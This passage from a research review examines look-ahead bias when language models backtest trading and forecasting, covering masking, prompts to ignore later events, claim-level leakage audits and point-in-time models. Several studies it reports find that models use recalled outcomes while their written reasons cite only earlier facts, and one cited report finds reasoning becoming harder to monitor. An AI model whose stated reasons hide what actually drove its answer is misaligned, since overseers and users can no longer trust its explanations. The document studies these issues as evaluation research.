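Other traders can make a genuine signal less profitable. Dehkordi and colleagues cite research showing that return signals earn less after publication. A language model's release has a similar effect if many traders start using it to read the same news. Because suppliers usually release a model within months of its cutoff, the extra competition begins in the period that researchers treat as free of memorisation.

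Small samples also make the comparison harder. Given only the company's ticker symbol and the dates, GPT-5.6 Luna predicted the direction of the share's reaction for 59.2% of earnings announcements before its cutoff and 53.3% after it. The later group contained only 137 announcements, so the standard error of the difference is about 4.8 points, and chance could explain the fall. How often the model traded is more informative, since it traded on 173 announcements before the cutoff and on none afterwards.

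### Recall behind a stable result

If performance stays the same across the cutoff, A₂ may have risen enough to offset the loss of recall. In Gao and colleagues' study, for instance, headline judgements predicted returns better after Llama-3.3-70B's cutoff than before it.

A model may also remember outcomes without using them in the task. When given no news, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly predicted the direction of 57.9% of the reactions to announcements, while no agent that read the news exceeded 54.5%. Yet its trading agent did about equally well with and without company names, both before and after the cutoff, which on its own might suggest that the model had no memory of the announcements.

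Wang found the same contrast over longer periods. When asked to recall how individual shares had moved over 20-day windows in 2022, GPT-5.6 Luna gave answers that had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves. But none of its trading runs had a significant alpha, in 2022 or any other year, so there was no significant excess return that could disappear after the cutoff. A different prompt or task could still lead the model to use those memories.

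## Hiding names and dates from the model

Documents from before and after a model's training cutoff differ in market conditions as well as in what the model could have memorised. Masking keeps market conditions the same by testing the model twice on one document, once as published and once without the names, dates and other details that identify it. The model can recall how a share moved on a given day only if it can work out which share and day are involved. If its forecast stays the same when all such details are removed, the forecast is less likely to come from recall of that firm's outcome.

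A forecast that gets worse is harder to interpret, because a company's name does more than unlock stored outcomes. It also brings in general knowledge about the company, which may improve the model's reading of the text or interfere with it. If masking removes all recall, then:

named result − masked result = recall + useful knowledge − interference

A difference of zero could therefore mean that none of these effects exists, or that they cancel out.

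### Headlines about "Blahblahblah"

An early test found that hiding company names changed the results, but in the unexpected direction. Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, asked GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model whose training data ended in September 2021, whether each headline was good or bad for a company's share price. They then simulated buying the share after good news and betting against it after bad news. They repeated the exercise after replacing the company's name, and up to 20 of its products and services, with "Blahblahblah".

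The table gives the average daily returns in basis points, before trading costs. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two versions really earned the same on average.

| Headlines | Period | Original | Masked | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collected from the web | January 2015 to September 2021 | 25.08 | 30.97 | 0.066 |
| Collected from the web | October 2021 to December 2022 | 16.32 | 11.09 | 0.23 |
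| Thomson Reuters, S&P 500 companies | January 2015 to September 2021 | 10.74 | 13.84 | 0.017 |
| Thomson Reuters, S&P 500 companies | October 2021 to December 2022 | 6.07 | 12.23 | 0.064 |

Within the training period, trading on the masked headlines earned more than trading on the originals in both collections. Glasserman and Lin reason that knowing the next day's return could only have improved results on the original headlines, so the company names must have hurt results in some other way. They call this the distraction effect, in which general knowledge of a company interferes with the model's reading of the text.

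One example is a headline about Pfizer's $160 billion deal to buy Allergan, a rival drug company. With Allergan's name in the headline, GPT-3.5 rated the news as bad for Allergan's shares, citing debt and the difficulty of combining the two companies. With the name hidden, it rated the news as good. The shares rose 6% in the next trading period, but fell 15% when the deal collapsed six months later.

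If GPT-3.5 had learned about the collapse in training, its mistake came from information about the future. Glasserman and Lin count such cases as distraction because they reserve "look-ahead bias" for knowledge of what happened immediately after the news. Under the broader definition, using information about the collapse is also look-ahead bias, even though it made the forecast worse. The better results with masked headlines therefore don't show that GPT-3.5's forecasts were unaffected by information about later events.

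After September 2021, any distraction had to come from older knowledge. The gap for web headlines changed sign and was no longer close to significant, so Glasserman and Lin infer that most of the distraction came from knowledge of the future. The Thomson Reuters headlines give little support for this, because their gap doubled from 3.1 to 6.2 basis points. Its p-value rose only because the later period had 314 trading days instead of 1,695.

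The masking was also incomplete. One headline became "'Halo Infinite' delayed, will not debut with new Blahblahblah", which still identifies Microsoft to anyone who knows the game. Some of the returns from masked headlines may therefore also come from recall.

### Entity neutering

Joseph Engelberg, Asaf Manela, William Mullins and Luka Vulicevic developed a more thorough method in the working paper *Entity Neutering*. It uses one language model to remove identifying information and another to check the result. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, followed it in these steps:

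1. A model replaces names, dates, numbers and other identifying terms with placeholders.
2. A separate model tries to name the company and the date. The text passes if the guessed name is not close to the real one and the guessed date is more than seven days off.
3. If the text fails, the first model paraphrases it to remove recognisable phrasing. "Speaking first today" might become "We will begin today with remarks from".
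4. The separate model tries again. If it still succeeds, a new round begins with stricter masking instructions.

The process stops after three rounds at most and keeps the last version, even if that version has not passed.

Engelberg and colleagues applied their method to more than 500,000 financial news articles. Afterwards, ChatGPT and other models identified the companies no more often than chance. Among the articles that the models could not identify, the sentiment of the original and neutered versions agreed more than 90% of the time, and the two predicted returns about equally well. The researchers treat any difference in predictive power as an upper bound on look-ahead bias.

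This bound assumes that masking removes all recall, since any that remains raises both results and drops out of the difference. It also assumes that the names don't distract the model and lower the original result. If recall adds five basis points to the original result and distraction subtracts four, the difference is only one basis point.

### Identifying masked companies

Masking does not remove all recall for longer texts. Lopez-Lira and colleagues used entity neutering on chief executives' opening statements from earnings calls, then asked GPT-4o for the company, quarter and year. One neutered statement had no names, figures, places or dates, but it still mentioned production bottlenecks, a retail division, design centres and a change in tax law. GPT-4o correctly identified the furniture company Ethan Allen and the first quarter of 2018.

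They also tested masked headlines, individually and in groups of at least ten about the same company in the same month. All results below are for texts from before GPT-4o's cutoff.

| Masked text | Companies | Right company | Right year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening statement | Apple | 100% | 96% |
| Opening statement | Meta | 100% | 73% |
| Opening statement | Microsoft | 100% | 62% |
| Opening statement | Largest third | 66% | 45% |
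| Opening statement | Smallest third | 31% | 33% |
| A month's headlines | Seven large technology companies | 70% | 33% |
| One headline | Largest tenth | 7.5% | not reported |

GPT-4o gave the exact quarter for 93% of Apple's calls but for only 2% of Meta's and 1% of Microsoft's. Without the quarter, a model cannot link a call to the price reaction that followed. It may still have memorised that Meta's shares multiplied in value over the following years, which could make its assessment of any Meta call more favourable.

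GPT-4o identified the company much less often from single headlines. For the largest companies, it was right 7.5% of the time, barely more than the 7.0% it would have achieved by always naming the company with the most headlines. Lopez-Lira and colleagues point out that 7.5% is over five times the 1.4% expected from picking one of the companies at random, but that comparison doesn't account for some companies appearing in the news far more than others.

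A model can also identify a company from text it has never seen. GPT-4o named the right company for 29% of the headline groups from after its cutoff and 21% of those from before it, although the later sample contained only 133 groups. It probably recognised the type of business. Once a model identifies the company in a masked pre-cutoff document, it can connect the document to outcomes it has memorised, even if it did not memorise the document itself.

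### Two conditions for valid masking

Lopez-Lira and colleagues set two conditions that masking has to meet:

1. **Future-invariance.** Later training makes no difference to the model's answer to the masked question.
2. **Detectable skill.** On masked documents from before the cutoff, the model does significantly better than a simple baseline.

The second condition is needed because a poor result on masked text could mean either that the model cannot forecast or that the masking removed the evidence it needed. When both conditions hold, the test shows that the model can forecast from masked text. It also measures how the model would have done with the original text, but only if masking does not change the forecast the model should make.

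Researchers often check the first condition by asking a model to identify the company, but if it fails, that doesn't prove the condition holds, because another prompt might succeed, as with other recall tests. Diffuse hindsight is a further problem because it can affect a model that doesn't know which company it is reading about. A model might read a masked 2006 call from a subprime lender pessimistically because it has learned what happened to nearly all such lenders, and searching for names would not reveal this.

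Lopez-Lira and colleagues therefore require a theoretical argument as well as a test in which the model fails to identify what was hidden. The argument has to explain why no remaining detail, such as the industry, the state of the economy or the type of event, could lead the model to later information. Economists who use instrumental variables must similarly argue that a variable affects the outcome through only one route, because the data alone cannot show this.

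They also write that a successful identification proves the first condition false. This is slightly overstated, since a model that recognises an Apple call may not use what it has memorised about Apple's shares.

### What the model loses with the names

Masking can weaken a forecast even when the model has nothing to recall. Wu and colleagues give the example of a company that announces 10,000 layoffs. This suggests deepening trouble at a struggling retailer, but may signal careful cost control at a profitable technology company. Masking turns both announcements into "FIRM_1 announced it will lay off NUMBER_1 employees".

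The test of this loss used 2,488 earnings calls from November 2023 to December 2024, after GPT-4o-mini's October 2023 cutoff, to keep the model's memory from interfering. GPT-4o-mini estimated the probability that the rating agency S&P would downgrade the company's credit within twelve months. It read each call in its original form, after entity neutering, and after the program spaCy had found names, dates and numbers and replaced them with labels.

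| Version of the call | Company identified | Rise in downgrade probability per standard deviation of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 6.1 points |
| spaCy | 67% | 4.7 points |
| Entity neutering | 9% | 4.9 points |

Both masked scores still predicted downgrades, but less well. When Wu and colleagues put a masked score and the original score into the same regression, the masked score added nothing detectable. Both methods lost about the same amount of predictive power, although spaCy left most of the companies identifiable. A researcher could thus lose predictive power by masking and gain little protection from recall. The 9% for entity neutering may be too low, because GPT-4o-mini did both the masking and the final identification test, and a stronger model might recognise more companies.

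The researchers then restored one kind of detail at a time to the spaCy versions. Restoring either numbers and dates or the names of companies and people raised the figure from 4.7 points to 5.8. Restoring places raised it only to 4.9. The details that most help a model forecast are therefore largely those that could identify the company and the date.

One test of how masking changed the forecasts had the model score ten credit-risk factors, such as liquidity and competitive position, and quote the passage behind each score. About 41% of the lost explanatory power came from cases where masking led the model to quote a different passage or none at all. The other 59% came from passages it still quoted but scored differently. The model generally rated risks higher when the company's identity was hidden.

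Wu and colleagues also looked for recall by adding calls from the year before the cutoff. The original scores predicted downgrades no better in that year, which gave no sign that memory had inflated the scores. However, the estimate is imprecise, and its 95% confidence interval does not rule out that memory added almost 3 points to the 6.1.

They propose the "anonymization gap" as a measure of how far masking has distorted the reading of each document. It is |A/ρ − R|, where R and A are the standardised scores from the original and masked versions and ρ is the correlation between them. Where the gap was one standard deviation larger, the masked score's relation to downgrades was 37% weaker for spaCy and 24% weaker for entity neutering. Calculating the gap requires no outcome data, but before the cutoff the gap can also arise because masking removes recall.

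In this study, original headlines from after the cutoff also predicted returns better than masked ones, the opposite of what Glasserman and Lin found for S&P 500 companies. GPT-4o-mini is newer than GPT-3.5 and may be less easily distracted, though the studies also differed in their masking methods and dates.

Another approach replaces identifying details instead of deleting them. *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (2025) substitutes similar details from a different text. The result reads like an ordinary document, but if the new name belongs to a real company, the model could draw on what it has memorised about that company instead.

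### Anonymised Chinese shares

Prices need masking too, because a price level can reveal both the share and the date. In the 56-share benchmark, Wang replaces tickers with codes and dates with day numbers, and rescales every price series to start at 100. Wang also rescales per-share dollar amounts in the headlines to match, so an analyst's price target keeps the same ratio to the current price.

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, tested ten language models on the CSI 300, an index of large companies listed in mainland China. The researchers, from Tsinghua University, the AI company Stepfun and other institutions, gave the models only prices, trading volumes and measures calculated from them. They hid the tickers and dates, including in tool results, but left the figures unchanged. The simulated trading ran from January 2024 to 10 April 2026.

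In a test of the masking, ten models were given 200 masked combinations of share and date. No model named the right share more than 3% of the time. A model included the share among five guesses and also came within seven trading days of the date in at most 1.5% of cases. The protection is much stronger than GPT-4o's results on masked calls would suggest, probably because prices contain no descriptions of a business. The 1.5% excludes cases where a model identified only the date, which could be enough to recall a market-wide rally.

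Only Stepfun's own model, Step-3.5-Flash, traded both with and without real names. With names, it justified purchases by calling Kweichow Moutai a "liquor leader" and Yangtze Power a defensive utility, descriptions that were not in the data. Without names, it cited only returns, volatility and similar measures. Its median return over ten short periods barely changed, from −2.11% with names to −1.83% without. Knowing that Moutai sells liquor is not look-ahead bias, since any investor in 2024 knew it.

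In the main test, all ten models traded without names or dates. Five of them beat the index, which returned 36.9%. Zhu and colleagues then asked how much of each return came from choosing individual shares, as opposed to holding shares of a type that happened to do well. For each day, they fitted this equation to all the shares:

rᵢ = f + Σₖ xᵢₖλₖ + εᵢ

Here rᵢ is the return of share i, and f is the return common to all shares. xᵢₖ measures how strongly the share has characteristic k, such as high volatility or strong recent performance, and λₖ is the return to that characteristic that day. The remainder, εᵢ, is specific to the share. Weighting these remainders by the agent's holdings gives the return from selection.

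| Model | Total return, median run | Average return | From the market | From style | From selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.3% | 70.3% | 41.8 | 29.2 | −0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 61.3% | 36.9% | 40.0 | 11.8 | −14.9 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | 61.0% | 53.3% | 42.5 | 15.5 | −4.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.8% | 51.8% | 35.0 | 16.6 | +0.2 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.3% | 48.6% | 29.6 | 26.4 | −7.4 |
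| Step-3.5-Flash | 21.9% | 33.3% | 29.5 | 17.5 | −13.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.3% | 23.4% | 38.3 | 23.6 | −38.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.4% | 18.6% | 38.5 | 23.1 | −43.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | −3.6% | 5.1% | 39.5 | 27.5 | −61.9 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | −24.2% | −23.7% | 32.1 | 22.0 | −77.8 |

The last three columns are in percentage points and add up to the average return. Market and style account for essentially all the gains. Only Claude Opus 4.7 avoided a loss from selection, and its gain of 0.2 points over more than two years is negligible.

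The ranking is uncertain. GPT-5.5's results varied widely between runs, with a median return of 61.3% but an average of 36.9%. The four models with the largest selection losses also traded most. They turned over their portfolios 73 to 101 times a year, compared with 14 to 44 times for the others, so trading costs may explain part of their losses.

Judged by Lopez-Lira and colleagues' conditions, this test does fairly well on future-invariance but detects no skill in choosing shares. The models may be unable to pick shares, or they may need the company names, news and accounts that the test withheld. Nine of the ten models never traded with real names, so their results cannot show how much recall would have added.

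## Telling the model to ignore the future and reading its stated reasons

Many backtests leave names and dates in the prompt and tell the model to ignore what it knows about later events. The trading agent in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, by Li and colleagues, received a share's ticker symbol, a date and a summary of past prices. Its prompt included the instruction "do not use any knowledge about events after" that date, and it had to give a short reason for every trade.

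Lopez-Lira and colleagues showed that a model's answers alone cannot prove it has obeyed an instruction to ignore later information. The answers can still show that it has not. In Sarkar and Vafa's test, for example, such an instruction only roughly halved the mentions of COVID-19. The model's written reasons can also be checked for failures.

### A pretended cutoff for GDP

Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o not to use information from after 2010 and asked it for US GDP growth in each quarter from 1990 to 2023. All these quarters came before the model's real training cutoff, so if the instruction worked, the answers should have become much worse after 2010.

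The researchers put the instruction in the system message (standing instructions given before the conversation), in the user message containing the question, or in both. Accuracy is how often the model was right about whether growth exceeded 2.5%.

| Place of the instruction | Accuracy to 2010 | Accuracy from 2011 | Average error from 2011 | Quarters declined from 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System message only | 97.6% | 98.0% | 0.05 points | 1 |
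| User message only | 98.8% | 66.7% | 0.61 points | 32 |
| Both | 97.6% | 69.2% | 0.59 points | 38 |

The instruction had no visible effect when it appeared only in the system message. An average error of 0.05 points over a period that includes the pandemic is far smaller than anyone forecasting in 2010 could have achieved.

The paper contrasts the 98.0% with an accuracy of 40% after the model's real cutoff. That 40% is a weak benchmark because the published table lists only six quarters, so a score of exactly 40% must mean two right out of five. The average error after the real cutoff was 0.95 points, 19 times as large as 0.05, but it comes from the same few quarters.

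The instruction did change the answers when it appeared in the user message. GPT-4o then declined to answer for most of the later quarters and gave only 13 or 18 answers for the rest, about two thirds of them correct. When the instruction was in both messages, nearly all the errors were overestimates, which either a genuine forecast or an imitation of one could produce. The claim that instructions fail is therefore based mainly on the system-message version.

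Another of their tests is closer to a backtest, because the pretended cutoff moved forward with the forecast date. For each trading day, they told GPT-4o in the user message to use no knowledge from after the previous day and asked for the closing level of the S&P 500. Its answers implied the right direction on 69.6% of days before the real cutoff, compared with 80.6% without the instruction and 42.2% after the real cutoff. The instruction suppressed some of the recall, but a trader with 69.6% accuracy would still have a Sharpe ratio of almost 7 in the earlier simple betting example.

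### Prohibitions and role play

*Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of telling a model to ignore information after a given date. One was an explicit restriction, such as "Use only information available before May 1, 2009", and the other asked the model to adopt a point of view, as in "Assume today is May 1, 2009". Models revealed less later information under the explicit restriction, both in short answers and in longer descriptions of a subject. They also revealed less when the instruction came before the question rather than after it.

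Both versions set the same limit, so a model that checked the date of each fact should have done equally well with either. Ding and colleagues conclude that the wording steers the model towards a period without making it check dates. They then train models to check them.

Their finding about position does not hold in every setting. In the GDP test, the system message also came before the question, yet an instruction placed only there had no effect. Their measure can also overcount leaks in market forecasts. For questions about a single event, it counts any answer that matches the real outcome as a leak, including a lucky guess that a share will rise.

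Better prompts can reduce leakage further, but there is no sign that they eliminate it. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past? (2026)* proposes recall-based prompting and warns that it "cannot guarantee true forgetting".

### Consequences of events the question does not mention

Instructions work much better for some questions than for others. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B pretended cutoffs and measured how often their answers changed to suit the earlier date:

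- **Changed facts (82.5%).** With a cutoff in 2022, the president of the United States should be Joe Biden.
- **Changed meanings (70%).** With a cutoff around 2010, "TikTok" should mean the sound of a clock.
- **Consequences of later events (19.2%).** With a cutoff in 2018, the Tokyo Olympics should take place in 2020, because the pandemic that delayed them until 2021 had not yet happened.

A question about a share price is most like the Olympics example, because the answer depends on later events that the question doesn't mention. A model may not mention the pandemic and still give an answer that only the pandemic explains.

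Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, did much better on these consequences. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 70–72% of the time and OpenAI's o3 48–53%, compared with 13–15% for DeepSeek-V3 and 14–20% for GPT-4o. However, a model can work out the expected year of the Olympics from the four-year cycle, whereas it has no such rule for working out what a forecaster would have said about next month's share price.

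### Pretended and real ignorance

A more direct test compares a model that has been told to ignore an outcome with one that cannot know it. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with nine models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. They used 477 yes-or-no questions from tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus. The answers to 201 of them became known before the earliest of the models' training cutoffs, and the answers to the other 276 after the latest. To make a model ignore an outcome, they told it to pretend that its cutoff was 1 January 2023, before any of the answers were known.

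Forecast error here is the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Without the instruction, the models averaged 0.11 on the earlier questions and 0.24 on the later ones, where they did hardly better than always answering 50%. The instruction closed 48% of the gap between these scores. The remaining gap was 0.086 for the three reasoning models and 0.064 for the other six. However, an overview diagram in the paper shows scores of 0.13 and 0.26 with the instruction, which would mean that the gap did not shrink, so the exact size of the remaining gap is uncertain.

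Two checks suggest that the later questions were not simply harder. Human forecasters on Metaculus scored about the same on both sets, with 0.232 on the earlier questions and 0.243 on the later ones. The researchers also compared two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data run to about the end of that year, scored 0.136, better than the 0.204 scored by GPT-5.1, which has a September 2024 cutoff. On questions whose answers neither model could have known, GPT-5.1 did slightly better (0.21 against 0.23), so DeepSeek's advantage probably came from what it had learned about that quarter. This comparison is good evidence of leakage, although it covers only two models and three months.

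The remaining gap was largest for politics and geopolitics (0.111) and smallest for business (0.010). Even the business gap is a concern for trading. A forecaster who knows 4% of outcomes and says 50% for the rest also gains 0.010, and in the betting example, recalling the outcome on about 4% of days was enough to look like skill.

### Reasoning that contains no later facts

Li and colleagues asked the models to write out their reasoning and had GPT-4o search it for facts from after the pretended cutoff. When the models were told to ignore the future, more than 98% of the texts contained none. Human readers agreed with GPT-4o's judgement in 94% of a sample of 36. However, a model can use a later fact without mentioning it, and this check would miss such cases.

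The forecasts were still better for outcomes the models could have memorised. Asking for written reasoning did not reduce the gap that remained after the instruction. It rose from 0.086 to 0.097 for the reasoning models and from 0.064 to 0.067 for the others.

Two forecasts made under a pretended cutoff of January 2023 show that a model's stated reasons sometimes reveal a leak and sometimes leave it unclear whether there was one. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a probability of 100% that a new country would join NATO in 2023. Its reasons included ratifications by the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments, which took place that March, so checking the dates reveals the leak. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a probability of 4% that Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by the start of 2024. Its only stated evidence was the history of other wars, from which it estimated a probability of 10–20%. The final forecast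 may have been lower because neither side seemed ready to stop fighting or because the model had learned that the war continued, and the stated reasons are compatible with both.

Li and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, which rewards models for correct answers, teaches reasoning models to construct acceptable arguments for outcomes they already know. Their experiment doesn't test this explanation, and the reasoning models may have memorised more. Their results also don't contradict the better performance of reasoning models on the Olympics type of question, because working out what people expected in 2018 is a reasoning problem with a definite answer. When a forecast has no such answer, remembering the outcome can still shift the probability a model gives.

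### Auditing a rationale claim by claim

Even when the written reasons do contain a later fact, it may have had little influence on the forecast. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, try to measure that influence in four steps:

1. They split the model's rationale into claims, each of which makes one checkable statement.
2. They sort the claims into nine categories. Definitions and stable facts count as safe. The outcome itself and its consequences count as leaked. The remaining claims need a date.
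3. A language model judges whether the date given for a claim is plausible. If it isn't, a web search looks for the earliest time the public could have known the claim. A vague date such as "2023" counts as the last day of that year.
4. They calculate how much each claim contributed to the forecast, using its Shapley value.

Shapley values, a method from game theory, divide a joint result among its contributors. The researchers rerun the model with different subsets of the claims and average what each claim adds across every possible order of the claims. Suppose claim A alone raises the forecast's score by 0.2, claim B alone by 0.1, and both together by 0.4. A adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes after B, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.25. The same calculation gives B 0.15.

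The leakage rate is the leaked claims' share of the total:

leakage rate = Σ|φᵢ|ℓᵢ / Σ|φᵢ|

Here φᵢ is the Shapley value of claim i, and ℓᵢ is 1 if the claim is leaked and 0 otherwise. If only A is leaked, the rate is 0.25/0.40, or 62.5%.

One question was whether Elon Musk would face sanctions for a tweet about buying out Tesla, with a forecast date of 1 September 2018. Qwen3.5-35B supported its forecast with seven claims. Three correctly described events in August, such as the tweet and the jump in Tesla's share price. Three more described a settlement with the American securities regulator. The model dated the settlement to late August, but it took place on 29 September. The seventh claim gave the size of the fine, $20 million. The leakage rate was 46%. An audit that relied on the model's own dates would have missed the three settlement claims.

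### What 2,769 forecasts showed

Zhang and colleagues applied the audit to 1,942 questions whose answers became known before the training cutoffs of all three models tested, and 827 whose answers became known after all three cutoffs. Each cell of the table gives percentages for Qwen3.5-35B, Kimi-K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, in that order. Accuracy is one minus the Brier score.

| Method | Leakage, earlier questions | Leakage, later questions | Accuracy, earlier questions |
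|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 5.2 / 2.7 / 1.0 | 0.6 / 0.5 / 0.2 | 80.5 / 86.8 / 83.9 |
| Instruction and self-check | 1.6 / 1.7 / 0.8 | 0.5 / 0.4 / 0.2 | 79.9 / 86.8 / 84.0 |
| Instruction and web search | 13.1 / 8.9 / 4.7 | 16.7 / 17.0 / 18.5 | 85.4 / 87.8 / 84.2 |
| TimeSPEC | 1.8 / 1.0 / 0.8 | 3.7 / 2.7 / 4.2 | 83.9 / 87.4 / 83.9 |

With only an instruction to ignore the future, leakage was five to nine times as high on the earlier questions as on the later ones. The small rates on the later questions came from invented claims that happened to carry a later date. A later date in the reasoning therefore does not quite prove leakage, but a correct and specific later fact does, provided it was not in the model's input.

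Web search also leaked later information. The models could not have memorised the answers to the later questions, so the leaks of 17–19% must have come from the pages they found. The search's date filter let through pages with wrong dates and pages edited later. Stricter filtering helps. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) also had a language model screen the search results, and an audit then found later information in 1.5% of those that remained. To limit recall, Murphy chose models whose stated cutoffs came before the forecast dates, rather than relying on an instruction.

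The self-check had the model look for leaked claims in its own rationale and rewrite the forecast without them. This removed over two thirds of Qwen's measured leakage, yet accuracy fell by only 0.6 points. The leaked claims may have mattered little, or the model may have kept using knowledge it no longer mentioned. The audit cannot distinguish these two explanations because it divides credit only among the claims in the text. A forecast that came entirely from memory but cited only facts known at the time would have a leakage rate of zero.

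Such cases may become more common. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

### Forecasts from verified claims only

TimeSPEC, the last method in the table, uses the audit to build the forecast:

1. The model searches for material from before the forecast date and drafts a forecast with reasons.
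2. A supervising model splits the reasons into claims, dates them and rejects the leaked ones.
3. If it rejects any, the model runs new searches and writes a second draft, which the supervisor also checks.
4. A final step produces the forecast from the question and the verified claims alone.

Zhang and colleagues tried this on a task where memory should help a lot. Qwen3.5-35B ranked groups of five S&P 500 shares by their returns over six months, starting on 1 December 2019, before anyone outside China could have known of COVID-19. With only an instruction, the average rank correlation with the true order was about 0.41, and the leakage rate was 26%. The self-check halved the correlation to 0.20, and with TimeSPEC it was 0.23. Removing the leaked claims therefore removed much of the apparent skill in this test. The self-check hardly changed the score for 100 American court cases, where earlier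 rulings are more informative.

One group contained Moderna, the vaccine maker. When only instructed to ignore the future, the model ranked all five shares correctly, but five of its nine claims were leaked, including one about Moderna's vaccine work in January 2020. TimeSPEC excluded these claims and still put Moderna first, citing the share's recovery in 2019. An analyst at the time might have made the same choice, but knowledge of the pandemic might also have led the model to select that recovery as evidence. The sample also contains hindsight, because Moderna did not join the S&P 500 until 2021.

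Zhang and colleagues describe TimeSPEC's result as what an honest analyst could have produced before the pandemic. That is probably too generous, since its leakage rate was still 12% and a rank correlation of 0.23 would be remarkable for a real forecaster. Luck may have contributed to the correlation, though, because all the rankings cover the same six months.

The researchers acknowledge that TimeSPEC blocks the model's memory without removing it. They also write that no unverified knowledge can influence the final answer, but the design does not ensure this. The final step relies on a prompt telling the model to use only the verified claims, and the model still has its memory and can see which companies and dates are involved. Masking those details in the final step would make the method less dependent on the model following the prompt.

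## Comparing with models that never saw the future

A point-in-time model is trained only on material up to the forecast date, so it cannot recall later outcomes. Suppose a researcher has two versions of one language model, one with a training cutoff of December 2018 and the other with a cutoff of December 2024. The researcher gives both versions the same headlines from 2019 and has them predict the next day's returns. Only the later version could have learned those returns in training, so a better result from it points to look-ahead bias.

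This design is the closest thing to a controlled experiment in the field. Both versions are tested on the same market, which removes the main problem of comparing periods before and after a cutoff. The headlines keep their names and dates, so the test doesn't lose information as methods such as entity neutering do. The design also makes the forecast that Lopez-Lira and colleagues call Y* observable. However, the two versions can still differ in more than their knowledge of outcomes.

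### Building a series of dated models

*Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) introduces two series of language models with yearly versions from 1999 to 2024. ChronoGPT has 1.55 billion parameters and predicts the next token. ChronoBERT is about a tenth the size and fills in missing words, which suits it to producing embeddings. Good text from before 2000 is scarce, so the first versions learned from only 7 billion tokens, which ChronoGPT processed about ten times. For each later year, the team continued training the previous version on that year's text.

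Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026) used the same approach on a larger scale in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*. They trained their main model, PIT-4B, which has 4.2 billion parameters, on one trillion tokens of web text in date order, and saved a version at the end of each year from 2013 to 2024. In *DATEDGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) instead trained a separate model for each of those twelve years, each with 1.3 billion parameters and trained on about 100 billion tokens. Their team includes Gao, Jiang and Yan, who devised the lookahead propensity test. All these series have published parameters, so other researchers can check them, unlike the proprietary Pitinf models in *Look-Ahead-Bench*.

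Continued training takes less computation than training a new model from scratch each year, but it gives the later versions an advantage. The 2024 version of PIT-4B has processed far more text than the 2013 version. Kelly and colleagues also lowered the learning rate over the second half of training, which usually improves a model. The learning rate controls the size of each change to the parameters. A better result from the 2024 version may therefore reflect a better ability to interpret text as well as memorisation. Yan and colleagues avoid much of this problem by giving every model the same amount of training.

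### Misdated and selected text

How well a point-in-time model excludes future information depends on the dates on its training text. PIT-4B and DatedGPT both learned from versions of FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. Kelly and colleagues describe its dates as publication dates, but Yan and colleagues explain that they record when a program copied each page from the web. The copying date is safer, since a copy made in 2015 cannot contain anything written in 2016. The drawback is that some of the text may be stale, because a page copied in 2015 may date from the 1990s.

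Publication dates can make text seem older than it is, because a website can keep a page's original date after an editor has updated the text. He et al., who used archived news, scientific papers and old copies of web pages, also warn that digitising a printed document can give it the wrong date.

He and colleagues also used a modern classifier to keep only high-quality, "textbook-like" text, and DatedGPT's training text comes from a collection chosen for its educational value. A modern classifier might favour old articles whose views later became accepted, though the effect is probably small for news about individual shares.

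### Instruction data written by newer models

A model trained only to predict the next token often continues a question instead of answering it. Developers therefore fine-tune it on examples of instructions and good responses, but newer language models generated many of the available examples. An example response about managing a bank's risks might reflect lessons from the 2008 financial crisis even if it mentions nothing from after 2005.

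In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) took the training examples for the chat version of ChronoGPT from three public collections, one of which came from GPT-3. They had GPT-4.1 reject any conversation that referred to something that was created or first became important after 1999. They kept the roughly 425,000 examples that GPT-4.1 accepted with the highest confidence and used them for every version of the model.

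Kelly and colleagues had GPT-5-nano apply a looser rule, rejecting facts that could go out of date. Their instructions accept "React 18 introduced concurrent rendering" because this fact about a programming tool will always be true. But React 18 came out in 2022, so the rule would let a model with a 2013 cutoff learn about it. Facts about software rarely reveal a share price, but the example shows that a permanent fact may not have been available at the cutoff.

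Yan and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Pro write new question-and-answer pairs from each year's own documents. A script rejected any pair containing a word that was neither in the source document nor on a list of basic connecting words. This is the strictest of the three methods, but their conclusion that the pairs contain no information beyond the source document is slightly too strong. A 2026 model chose the questions, and it could have arranged the permitted words into a claim that the document did not make.

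### Looking for leaks

He and colleagues tested for leaks by having each version of ChronoGPT name incoming American presidents and complete sentences about major events. For inaugurations before their cutoffs, the versions named the correct president 77 times out of 78. For later inaugurations they were right 4 times out of 78, each time naming Donald Trump for 2025. Those four answers came from versions with cutoffs between 2017 and 2020, which probably repeated the most recent president in the prompt. None of the 76 completions about events after the cutoffs was correct.

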